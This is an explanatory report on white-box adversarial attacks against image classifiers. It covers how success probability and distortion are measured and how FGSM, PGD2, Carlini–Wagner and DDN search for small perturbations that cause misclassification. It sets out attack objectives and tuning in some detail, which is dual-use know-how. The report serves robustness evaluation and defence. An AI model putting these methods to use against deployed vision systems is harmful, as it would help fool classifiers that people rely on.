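# Success probability and distortion in white-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

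## What a white-box attack on an image classifier does

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "fire engine" or the digit 7. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and computed changes that a person could hardly see but that made the network label them wrongly. They called the changed pictures adversarial examples. An attack is a procedure for computing such a change, and a white-box attack uses complete knowledge of the classifier.

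An attack is judged by its success probability and the size of the changes it needs. The success probability is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify. An attacker who accepts larger changes will fool the classifier on more images, so the smallest change that suffices depends on how many images the attack must succeed on.

In *Smooth adversarial examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020) reported a result that seems to conflict with this trade-off. They took the attack from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and required the change to be smooth wherever the picture is smooth. On Inception v3, a widely used network for photographs, the success probability stayed at 0.99 while the average size of the change fell by almost two fifths. The team called this surprising, and it is, because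 one would expect the requirement to cause more failures or larger changes. It only rules out possible changes, so the smallest change that meets it cannot be smaller than the smallest change without it.

### Pixels, scores and the gradient

A grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a vector of hw numbers, and a colour image is a vector of 3hw numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each number lies between 0 and 1, so an image x with n numbers is a point in $[0,1]^n$. The attacked image is x + r, where r is the perturbation.

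The network turns x into k scores $y_1, \dots, y_k$, one per class, known as logits. The prediction p(x) is the class with the highest logit. Most networks also pass the logits through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one, so that they read as probabilities; the order of the classes stays the same. If t is the true class, the margin

$$m(x) = y_t - \max_{i \neq t} y_i$$

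is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. An attacker wants to push it below zero.

The tool for that is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image: n numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that value changes. Training a network relies on the same calculus with the roles reversed. There the images stay fixed and the network's parameters move; in an attack the parameters stay fixed and the image moves. For a small perturbation, with g for the gradient,

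$$m(x+r) \approx m(x) + g \cdot r,$$

and among all perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one pointing directly against g lowers this sum the most. The simplest attacks take a step in that direction, cut any value that has left [0,1] back to the limit, compute the gradient afresh and go again. Better ones differ in how they choose the steps and how they keep r small.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a school bus. The smallest change that works for an untargeted attack is the smallest that works for any of the wrong labels, so a targeted attack never needs a smaller one. All the tests in *Smooth adversarial examples* are untargeted.

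### Why evaluators give the attacker everything

Few real attackers know every parameter of the system they want to fool. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the white-box assumptions as very strong. It regards black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, as the most practical kind. It still analyses white-box attacks, mainly because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face and show whether a proposed protection works.

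Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use a numerical example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to show the value of worst-case testing. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell the system from one that never fails. A tester who deliberately searches for the failure may well find it. They also invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the adversary knows how the system works. Robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but the reverse is not true. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker without access to the target can train a substitute network, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the target.

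A defence's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017, in which teams submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's work. The winning defence labelled 95 percent of the attacked images correctly, averaged over all the attacks, but only 12 percent under the attack that was most effective against it.

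Full knowledge of the classifier does not guarantee that an attack will find a small harmful perturbation, even when one exists. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by setting it to zero almost everywhere, but leave the boundary between classes roughly where it was. Researchers call this gradient masking. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, although another search method could still find a small harmful perturbation.

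### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for the size of a perturbation as a p-norm:

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm (p = 2) is the Euclidean length, which can stay low even when every pixel changes slightly. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The L0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ. Unless another norm is named, distortion means the L2 norm of r with pixel values in [0,1].

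These norms give an attack a definite quantity to minimise. None of them is a model of human sight, and Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of them is the best.

### Two problems, one trade-off

The minimum-distortion problem asks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x+r) \neq t,\; x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Szegedy and colleagues stated it first, in a targeted version. An attack on this problem is a minimum-norm attack.

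The fixed-budget problem sets a maximum distortion ε in advance and asks how far the attacker can push the classifier within it:

$$\min_{r} m(x+r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_2 \leq \varepsilon,\; x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Other versions replace the margin with the probability of the true class, or maximise a training loss. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compares the two problems and uses a measure suited to each: the success probability as a function of ε when the distortion budget is fixed, and the expected distortion when success is required.

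A perfect search would make the two problems interchangeable. A budget ε is enough for image x exactly when ε is at least its least distortion d*(x), counting a tie between classes as an error. If five images have least distortions of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2 and 5.0, a budget of 1 fools the classifier on two of them, a budget of 2 on three, and only a budget of 5 or more on all five. These distances determine the success probability at every budget, and they can be recovered by testing enough budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this link to plot a classifier's accuracy against budget from the distances that minimum-norm attacks find. A test at a single budget gives only one point on that curve.

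Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a neural network, so the distance an attack returns is only an upper bound on d*(x), and the attack may miss a smaller perturbation. Restricting r to smooth perturbations can raise the true minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. If the smoothed attack still found smaller perturbations, the unsmoothed attack must have returned perturbations well above the minimum size on many images, which makes the finding mainly about the two search procedures.

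### The case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a classifier with two classes that computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and decides by the sign of the result. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way there is the perpendicular:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

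The least distortion is the margin divided by the norm of w.

Take w = (3, 4), whose norm is 5, and an input with f(x) = −10, so that the margin is 10. The least distortion is 10/5 = 2, and the perturbation is 10 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6). It raises the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, just enough to reach the boundary; any tiny extra push crosses it. (The example ignores the limits of [0,1] to keep the numbers round.)

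If we add a crude smoothness requirement that both values change by the same amount, the answer becomes (1.43, 1.43). Its L2 norm is 2.02, slightly larger than without the requirement, as the general argument implies. Even without the requirement, this perturbation is the smallest in the L-infinity norm, which measures only the larger of the two changes. In the L1 norm, the smallest perturbation without the requirement leaves the first value alone and changes the second by 2.5.

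The formula may also explain why perturbations of photographs can be so faint. If all n weights have the same size a, the norm of w is a√n, and each pixel value has to move by only the margin divided by a × n. With hundreds of thousands of values, tiny changes that all push the same way add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on a small network for handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for that network, with an average root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel, made it misclassify every image. Random noise more than four times as strong, at 0.3, made it misclassify 4.3 percent.

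With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a flat boundary between the true class and each rival, and the least distortion is the distance to the nearest boundary, which may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose one rival scores 6 points below the true class and their weight vectors differ by a vector of norm 2. The boundary with that rival is at distance 3. If another rival scores 10 points below and the difference has norm 5, its boundary is closer, at distance 2. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient only estimates the distance. The estimate is good near x but may be poor further away.

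### How much is a distortion of 1?

L2 distortions are hard to picture because they depend on n, the number of values in the image. Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, and multiplying by 255 converts that to grey levels, the brightness steps used in ordinary image files. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, the size to which Fezza and colleagues cropped their photographs in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). Such an image has 268,203 values, so √n is about 518. A distortion of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 255/518, or about half a grey level per value.

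The unsmoothed attack in *Smooth adversarial examples* had an average distortion of 4.91 on Inception v3, which means it changed the values by about 2.4 levels on this scale. The smoothed version averaged 3.00, or about 1.5 levels. Another unsmoothed attack that the same team ran on the same network averaged 1.80, or 0.9 of a level. Szegedy and colleagues had reported a root-mean-square change of 0.0065 on an older photograph classifier, or 1.7 levels.

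Image files store pixel values as whole levels, so rounding to the nearest level erases any change of less than half a level. *Walking on the Edge* therefore requires an attack to output a properly rounded image, because rounding can considerably alter perturbations this small.

Distortions are also not directly comparable across datasets, because the same distortion can mean a different change per pixel. On a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a distortion of 1 is about 9 levels per pixel, some eighteen times as much as on an Inception v3 input.

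### The test material

Most experiments on these attacks use a few standard image collections. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

The "ImageNet" results in *Smooth adversarial examples* come from a set of 1,000 images that Google Brain made for its 2017 competition. Zhang and colleagues describe these as images from ImageNet, but according to Kurakin and colleagues they were new pictures that fit ImageNet's classes and were not in any public dataset. The organisers labelled them with an already trained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. That probably made the set easier than ImageNet itself, which is consistent with the high accuracy of the two standard photograph classifiers under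 attack, Inception v3 (0.96) and ResNetV2-50 (0.93).

Some tests use networks that have undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images so that the classifier learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)} \left[ \max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x+r, t) \right].$$

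The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, where S is the set of allowed perturbations and L is the training loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ so that even the best attack raises the loss as little as possible. In their 2017 experiments, which limited the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, the trained networks kept more than 89 percent accuracy on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks tried.

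## Measuring success and distortion together

Running an attack on a set of images produces a list with a distortion for each image that ends up misclassified and a gap for each image that does not. Comparing two attacks means comparing two such lists. In *Smooth adversarial examples* and *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang and colleagues reduce each list to two numbers and a curve.

### Three statistics

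Suppose a test set has N′ images and the classifier labels N of them correctly before any attack, so its accuracy is N/N′. The evaluation includes only those N images, because the classifier already gets the others wrong and each would count as a success with zero distortion.

Let $X_{suc}$ be the set of images on which the attack succeeds, $N_{suc}$ their number, and D(x) the distortion on image x. The success probability and the conditional average distortion are

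$$P_{suc} = \frac{N_{suc}}{N}, \qquad \bar{D} = \frac{1}{N_{suc}} \sum_{x \in X_{suc}} D(x).$$

The average distortion is "conditional" because it excludes failed attacks. The amount a failed attack changed the image, whether large or small, does not measure how much distortion would have been needed to cause an error.

The curve is the operating characteristic,

$$P(D) = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{x \in X_{suc} : D(x) \leq D\}\bigr|,$$

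the share of the N images that the attack fooled with distortion at most D. To draw it, sort the successful distortions and step up by 1/N at each one. The curve starts at 0 and levels off at $P_{suc}$ once D reaches the largest distortion in the list.

Both numbers can be read from the curve. The success probability is the height of the plateau, and the average is the area between the curve and the plateau, divided by the plateau's height:

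$$\bar{D} = \int_0^{D_{max}} \left(1 - \frac{P(D)}{P_{suc}}\right) dD.$$

These two numbers do not determine the curve, since many different curves share them. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang and colleagues also report one point from the middle of the curve, the success rate within a distortion limit of 2 for MNIST, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet.

### The same curve from the classifier's side

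Later benchmarks mostly plot robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may use a distortion up to ε. It is nearly P(D) turned upside down, but the denominator differs. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide by all test images when they compute accuracy and by the correctly classified ones when they compute the success rate of an untargeted attack. The two are therefore related by

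$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{N}{N'}\,\bigl(1 - P(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

With Inception v3's accuracy of 0.96, an attack that fools half of the eligible images within some budget leaves a robust accuracy of 0.48.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about a hundred attack implementations, defines robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. This works because its success rate covers all test images and counts the classifier's original mistakes as successes at distortion zero. In the example just given, this success rate would be 0.52, while P(D) is 0.50. The gap is small for an accurate classifier and grows as accuracy falls.

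Counting images that the network misclassifies before the attack also affects the median distortion. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reads the median off the robust-accuracy curve, at the budget where accuracy reaches 50 percent. A network that starts at 80 percent accuracy reaches 50 percent when the attack has fooled only 37.5 percent of the images the network labelled correctly.

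### Four images and three attacks

In a hypothetical example, three attacks target four images that a classifier labels correctly. Attack A fools the classifier on all four, with distortions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Attack B also fools it on all four, with distortions of 2, 2, 2 and 6. Attack C succeeds only on the first two images, with distortions of 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
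| P(2) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| P(3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| P(4) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| P(6) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Conditional average | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A has the lower mean distortion, 2.5 against 3, but B has the lower median, 2 against 2.5. Both summaries are valid, and they rank the attacks differently because the curves cross. A has the higher success rate for budgets from 1 up to 2, B from 2 up to 3, and A again from 4 up to 6. B is therefore better for an attacker whose changes must stay below 2.5, and A for one who needs to succeed on all four images while keeping the largest distortion small.

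A tester who wants to know how weak the classifier is should use both attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the strongest attack for each image. The smaller distortions for the images, in the order listed, are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their average is 2.25, which is lower than the average for either attack alone.

The curves also cross in real tests. In one experiment, *Smooth adversarial examples* computed perturbations against plain Inception v3 and tested them on a copy that first applied an edge-preserving blur to its input. This was a transfer test, since the attacker did not know about the blur. Within a distortion of 5, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) succeeded on 50 percent of the images and its smoothed version on 67 percent. With no limit on distortion, CW succeeded on 82 percent and the smoothed version on 68 percent.

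The ranking of classifiers can also change with the distortion budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy at several L2 budgets, and 17 of the networks moved by at least five places from one budget to another.

### What an average over successes hides

Attack C has by far the lowest average distortion in the table, but it does not beat A on any image. On the two images where C succeeds, A needs the same distortions. A's average is higher only because A also succeeds on the two harder images, which require distortions of 3 and 4.

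Averaging distortion over only the successful attacks introduces selection bias. An attack tends to fail on images that need large perturbations, and excluding those images lowers the average, so a weaker attack can have a lower average distortion than a stronger one.

*Walking on the Edge* tests DDN, an attack that shrinks its radius after each success and grows it after each failure, on an adversarially trained MNIST network. With 20 gradient steps, DDN succeeded on 43 percent of the images at an average distortion of 1.61. With 100 steps, it succeeded on all of them, and the average rose to 2.12. The extra steps improved the attack, raising the share of images fooled within a distortion of 2 from 32 to 48 percent, but the average alone would make it look almost a third worse.

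CW shows the same effect on CIFAR-10. It minimises a weighted sum of distortion and classification loss, and the right weight varies from image to image. With five weights run for 20 steps each, it succeeded on 99 percent of the images with an average distortion of 0.56. With one fixed weight run for 100 steps, the average distortion looked better at 0.38, but the success rate fell to 87 percent, and the share of images fooled within a distortion of 0.7 fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

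A median over all images avoids the problem if it ranks failures last, as though their distortion were infinite. But it has no finite value when more than half the attacks fail. Rony and colleagues could not report a median for CW on MNIST because it succeeded on only 3 percent of the images for one of their four networks. The median also doesn't show how much distortion the attacks ranked above it needed, or whether they failed. On ImageNet with the L1 norm, an attack called FMN had a lower median than the team's own attack, ALMA (7.58 versus 12.10), but FMN succeeded about 94 percent of the time and ALMA succeeded every time.

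Carlini and colleagues prefer to allow enough distortion for every attack to succeed. With no limit on distortion, any attack should reach 100 percent success, since it could replace the image with one from another class. An attack that falls short is probably being misapplied, and its curve should extend far enough to show whether it reaches 100 percent. Their alternative is to state a distortion limit and count every larger perturbation as a failure.

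The bias is too small to matter for the result that opened this report. CW and its smoothed version both succeeded on 99 percent of the images, so leaving out the failures cannot plausibly explain the difference in distortion. When the success probabilities differ, as in the blurred test, the averages are not enough without the curve.

### Making fixed-budget attacks comparable

Fixed-budget attacks do not minimize distortion within their limit. PGD2, which follows the gradient inside an L2 ball of chosen radius, usually ends on or near the ball's surface, so its average distortion mostly reflects the radius the experimenter picked. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, gave no average distortion for such attacks.

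Zhang and colleagues get around this by running the attack over the whole test set several times, with a different radius each time. They count an image as a success if any run succeeds on it, and D(x) is the smallest distortion among the successful runs. They then compute all three statistics as for any other attack.

A coarse grid of radii makes PGD2 look worse than it is. If the radii are 1, 2 and 3 and an image needs a distortion of 1.2, PGD2 fails at 1, succeeds at 2 and typically gets a distortion close to 2. Its operating characteristic therefore climbs in steps, as in the MNIST plot in *Smooth adversarial examples*.

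Testing a fixed-budget attack at several radii also gives it a fresh attempt at each one, and repeated attempts help even when the budget stays the same. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports results for APGD, a fixed-budget attack, under an L1 limit. One run succeeded on 88.71 percent of the images, the best of two on 91.14 percent and the best of five on 92.43 percent. FMN, the minimum-norm attack used as the reference, succeeded on 90.29 percent, so APGD scored below FMN with one run and above it with two.

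PGD2's other advantage comes from how gradients are counted. *Walking on the Edge* lists PGD2 at 100 gradients, which apparently covers only one radius, while CW's 100 gradients include its search over five weights at 20 steps each.

In *Smooth adversarial examples*, PGD2 had an average distortion of 1.80 on Inception v3, compared with 4.91 for CW, even though CW is supposed to come close to the minimum distortion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their new protocol, in which CW tunes its weight internally for each image while PGD2 is given a small set of radii externally. They consider the comparison fair because CW requires more computation. They also suspect that CW's optimiser is partly responsible.

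*AttackBench* replaces the grid with a search for each image. For L2 attacks, the search starts at a radius of 1. It halves the radius after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has found one radius that works and one that doesn't, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the two closest such radii. If the attack works on an image only at a radius of 0.3 or more, the search succeeds at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25, succeeds at 0.375 and 0.3125, and fails at 0.281. After ten runs, the smallest successful radius is about 0.301.

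That precision depends on the attack succeeding whenever the radius is large enough. If the attack fails at 0.5 through bad luck, the search treats 0.5 as too small and tests only larger radii from then on.

Cinà and colleagues also limit the whole search to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the classifier. A search split into ten runs gets about 100 steps per run, while a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps in one uninterrupted search. This favours attacks that converge quickly over those that need repeated runs. One software library ran APGD with five random starts per radius instead of one. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, its score for closeness to the best known distances fell from 90.9 to about 26 percent, because the restarts used up the queries before the search reached the smaller radii. The limit also puts CW at a disadvantage,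 because most implementations default to 10,000 steps for each weight they try, and here the whole search over weights has to fit within 2,000 queries.

Without a cap, the advantage reverses. Rony and colleagues used a targeted form of APGD to search for the smallest workable radius to within 0.01. On ImageNet it reached a median L2 distortion of 0.34, just below ALMA's 0.35, but it used about 12,000 queries per image against ALMA's 2,000. APGD is the better choice on median distortion alone, but probably not when the number of queries matters.

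### Rounding to whole pixel values

Attacks compute pixel values as real numbers, but image files store only whole levels, spaced 1/255 apart. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes how an array of real numbers that fools the classifier may stop fooling it after conversion to a file. Carlini and Wagner searched for adversarial images using real numbers, then rounded every value to the nearest level. If rounding had weakened the attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. They judged success only after rounding. They noted that rounding rarely matters for a cruder attack that changes pixel values by 10 percent.

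Rounding matters when an attack applies it after every small step. A step that changes every pixel value by 0.4 of a level rounds to zero, so that iteration has no effect. A step of 0.6 rounds up to a full level, which is two thirds larger than the original step.

Real steps change some values more than others. Zhang and colleagues model this in *Walking on the Edge* by giving the step a fixed length ρ and a random direction. For long steps, the rounding errors behave like independent noise, and the expected squared distortion after rounding is

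$$\mathbb{E}(D^2) = \rho^2 + \frac{n\Delta^2}{12}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{255}.$$

The added term is 0.34 for an Inception v3 input (n = 268,203) and 0.001 for an MNIST digit, so rounding hardly affects results on MNIST.

The formula fails for short steps because most values change by less than half a level, and rounding removes those changes. Under the same model, a step of length 0.1 on an Inception v3 input changes values by about a twentieth of a level, so rounding removes it entirely. A step of length 0.4 shrinks to about 0.21, and a step of length 1 grows to about 1.14.

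Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of handling this in BP, their attack that reduces distortion while moving along the class boundary. All three had a success probability of 1.00 against Inception v3.

| When BP rounds | Average distortion, 20 gradients | Average distortion, 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| At every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| At every step, with adapted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

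Rounding at every step lets later steps correct for its effects. In the last row, BP also adjusts each step before rounding. If the current image already fools the classifier, BP rescales the step so that the rounded image has the target distortion. Otherwise, it makes the step at least 0.1 long, so that rounding is less likely to erase it.

The 1.43 is odd, however. Rounding to the nearest level at most doubles a change, when half a level becomes a whole one, so it can at most double the distortion. BP without rounding averaged 0.16 at 100 gradients, so if the runs were otherwise alike, nearest rounding at the end should have given 0.32 or less.

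Truncating the fraction would have a much larger effect. A decrease of a thousandth of a level then becomes a decrease of a whole level, and if half of the 268,203 values decrease, the distortion is √134,101/255, or 1.44. This explanation is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues call the operation rounding, though they remark that other attacks typically truncate. If it is right, the first row of the table measures the harm from truncation as well as from waiting until the end.

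Rounding can also make successful attacks fail. Attacks that minimise distortion stop just across the boundary, so a small disturbance may push the image back. On CIFAR-10, CW with one fixed weight succeeded on 97 percent of the images before rounding and 87 percent after. The average distortion was 0.38 in both cases, so it did not reflect the drop in success.

Better rounding rules use the classifier. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that the rounding helps the attack. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of rounding as a separate optimisation problem. An image with n values has 2ⁿ possible roundings even if each value can only move to the level just below or just above, and the nearest rounding is not necessarily the best.

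*Smooth adversarial examples* allows pixel values to be any real number in [0,1] and describes no rounding step, unlike the same team's work on BP. This probably makes little difference to its main comparison. Nearest rounding would raise a distortion of 3.00 to about 3.06 and one of 4.91 to about 4.94, according to the formula for long steps.

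## How unconstrained attacks search for a small perturbation

No formula gives the smallest perturbation that makes a neural network misclassify an image, so an attack searches for it one gradient step at a time. The attack must cause misclassification while keeping the perturbation small, and a step that helps with one aim usually hurts the other. L2 attacks differ mainly in how they handle this conflict, and most of the gradient computations they waste come from handling it poorly.

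Let $x_k$ be the image after $k$ steps and $r_k = x_k - x$ its perturbation. Most of the attacks lower $\ell(x) = \log q_t(x)$, where $q_t$ is the softmax probability of the true class. Let $\hat g_k$ be the gradient of $\ell$ at $x_k$, scaled to unit length. The worked example is the earlier linear classifier, which has a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of length 5, so the least distortion is $10/5 = 2$.

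### Sign steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow's team introduced in 2014, uses a single gradient:

$$x_1 = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value up or down by ε. Carlini and Wagner note that it was designed to be fast rather than to find a minimal perturbation. Its L2 distortion is high because changing all n values by ε gives a norm of ε√n. For an Inception v3 input, this norm is already about 2 when ε is a single grey level (1/255).

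The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes several sign steps and after each one cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang et al.) reports that its average distortion on Inception v3 was 4.90 with both 20 and 100 gradients. The step size of 0.08 probably explains much of this. It equals about 20 grey levels, while a distortion of 4.90 corresponds to about 2.4 levels per value. A step longer than 2ε moves every value past the limit, and cutting the change back then leaves the value exactly ε above or below the original. The distortion therefore stays near ε√n for an image of n values, however long the attack runs.

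### PGD2: steps inside a ball

PGD2 replaces the sign with the gradient's actual direction. Its inputs are the image, its label, a radius ε, a step length α and a number of steps. Each iteration computes

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(\mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}(x_k - \alpha \hat g_k)\bigr).$$

The attack moves a distance α against the gradient. If the perturbation is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Clipping then brings any out-of-range pixel value back into [0,1].

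Dividing the gradient by its length matters because ℓ is almost flat when the classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1. A step proportional to the raw gradient would barely move the image at first and could be far too long later.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why attacking within a fixed distortion budget is easier than searching for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. An attack can enforce the budget by rescaling the perturbation, but no comparable formula finds the misclassified point nearest to an image.

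A drawback of PGD2 is that the user must choose the radius, and the attack does not correct a poor choice. Once the image has crossed the decision boundary, the remaining steps keep increasing the classifier's loss, and nothing in the update pulls the image back towards the original. Repeating the attack at several radii helps, but no run uses information from the others.

A poor choice of step length can also waste computation. Zhang and colleagues set the step length α to half the radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but to 3 on ImageNet, which is longer than the average distortion of 1.85 that PGD2 reached there with 100 gradients. One step of that length is larger than the whole perturbation built up before it, so shorter steps might have done better.

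### CW: one objective with a weight

CW puts both aims into a single objective. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \max(m(x'), 0), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1),$$

over w, a vector with one entry per pixel value. The first term is the squared distortion. The second is the margin loss, which is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between them. (An optional setting makes the attack continue until the classifier is wrong by a chosen margin.)

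The tanh function takes values between −1 and 1, so x′ is a valid image for any w. Carlini and Wagner compared this change of variable with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after each step can disrupt an optimiser that uses information from earlier steps, because it changes the image the optimiser produced. Clipping inside the objective makes the gradient zero for a value far outside [0,1], so the optimiser cannot use the gradient to bring the value back into range.

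CW searches for w with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable using running averages of past gradients. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three optimisers found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster.

The choice of loss made more difference. In targeted attacks on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, attacks using a margin loss computed from logits succeeded 100 percent of the time, with an average distortion of 3.47. When the margin was computed from softmax probabilities instead, only 44 percent succeeded, and the average distortion among those was 3.22. Attacks using a cross-entropy loss always succeeded, but their average distortion was 4.35.

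Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem to the flatness of the softmax. For the cross-entropy loss, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial one, so a weight large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large at the end. PGD2 avoids this by normalising the gradient, and CW by using logits, which change almost linearly along the path between the two images.

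#### Choosing the weight

Even with a good loss, the right λ differs from image to image. In the worked example, moving a distance s straight towards the boundary gives the objective

$$s^2 + \lambda \max(10 - 5s,\, 0).$$

Before the boundary, its slope is 2s − 5λ. If λ is below 0.8, the minimum lies at s = 2.5λ, short of the boundary, and the attack fails however long it runs. If λ is 0.8 or more, the minimum lies exactly at s = 2. More generally, leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the weight at which the nearest boundary point can become a minimum is

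$$\lambda^* = \frac{2\,d^*(x)}{\|\nabla m\|_2},$$

with the gradient taken at that point. The required weight grows with the distance to the boundary and falls with the steepness of the margin there.

Both quantities vary widely. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of 65,536. The best weight was often larger for adversarially trained networks, which is what the formula implies if training moved the boundary away from the images.

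A very large weight makes it harder for the optimiser to settle at the minimum, even though the minimum in the example stays at 2. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent crosses the boundary after eight steps, at a distance of 2.08. With λ = 8, its first step lands at 4, twice as far as necessary. The margin loss is now zero, so only the distortion term acts, and it shortens the perturbation by a fifth per step: 3.2, 2.56, 2.05, 1.64. At 1.64 the classifier is right again, so the margin loss returns at full strength and the next step moves the image to a distance of 5.31.

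Zhang and colleagues describe this oscillation in CW. Adam changes the size of the swings, but the objective still switches abruptly between pushing the image out and pulling it back.

According to Carlini and Wagner, a large weight on the classification loss can also lead the search to settle at a poor point on the boundary when images have many pixels. The first steps then follow whatever direction lowers that loss fastest and ignore distortion. On MNIST, weights below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest weight that works. The resulting distortion was within 5 percent of that at the best weight in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent.

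A binary search finds that weight by raising λ after a failed attack and lowering it after a successful one. Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 per image. Much of this computation is wasted, because a weight that is too small produces no adversarial image and each new weight requires another full optimisation. Most runs could also have been shorter, since in 92 percent of cases Adam came within 5 percent of its optimum in 1,000 iterations.

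### DDN: a radius that adapts

DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues designed as a faster alternative, has no weight. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and the classifier's answer determines only its length. The radius starts at $\rho_0 = 1$ and changes at every step:

$$\rho_{k+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\rho_k & \text{if the classifier is wrong on } x_k,\\ (1+\gamma)\rho_k & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

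The attack then takes a normalised gradient step, as PGD2 does, and rescales the perturbation to the new radius:

$$x_{k+1} = x + \rho_{k+1}\,\frac{r_k - \alpha \hat g_k}{\|r_k - \alpha \hat g_k\|_2}.$$

In each iteration, DDN rescales the perturbation to length $\rho_{k+1}$, even if this lengthens it, whereas PGD2 only shortens perturbations that are too long. DDN then clips and rounds the result. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and γ is 0.05.

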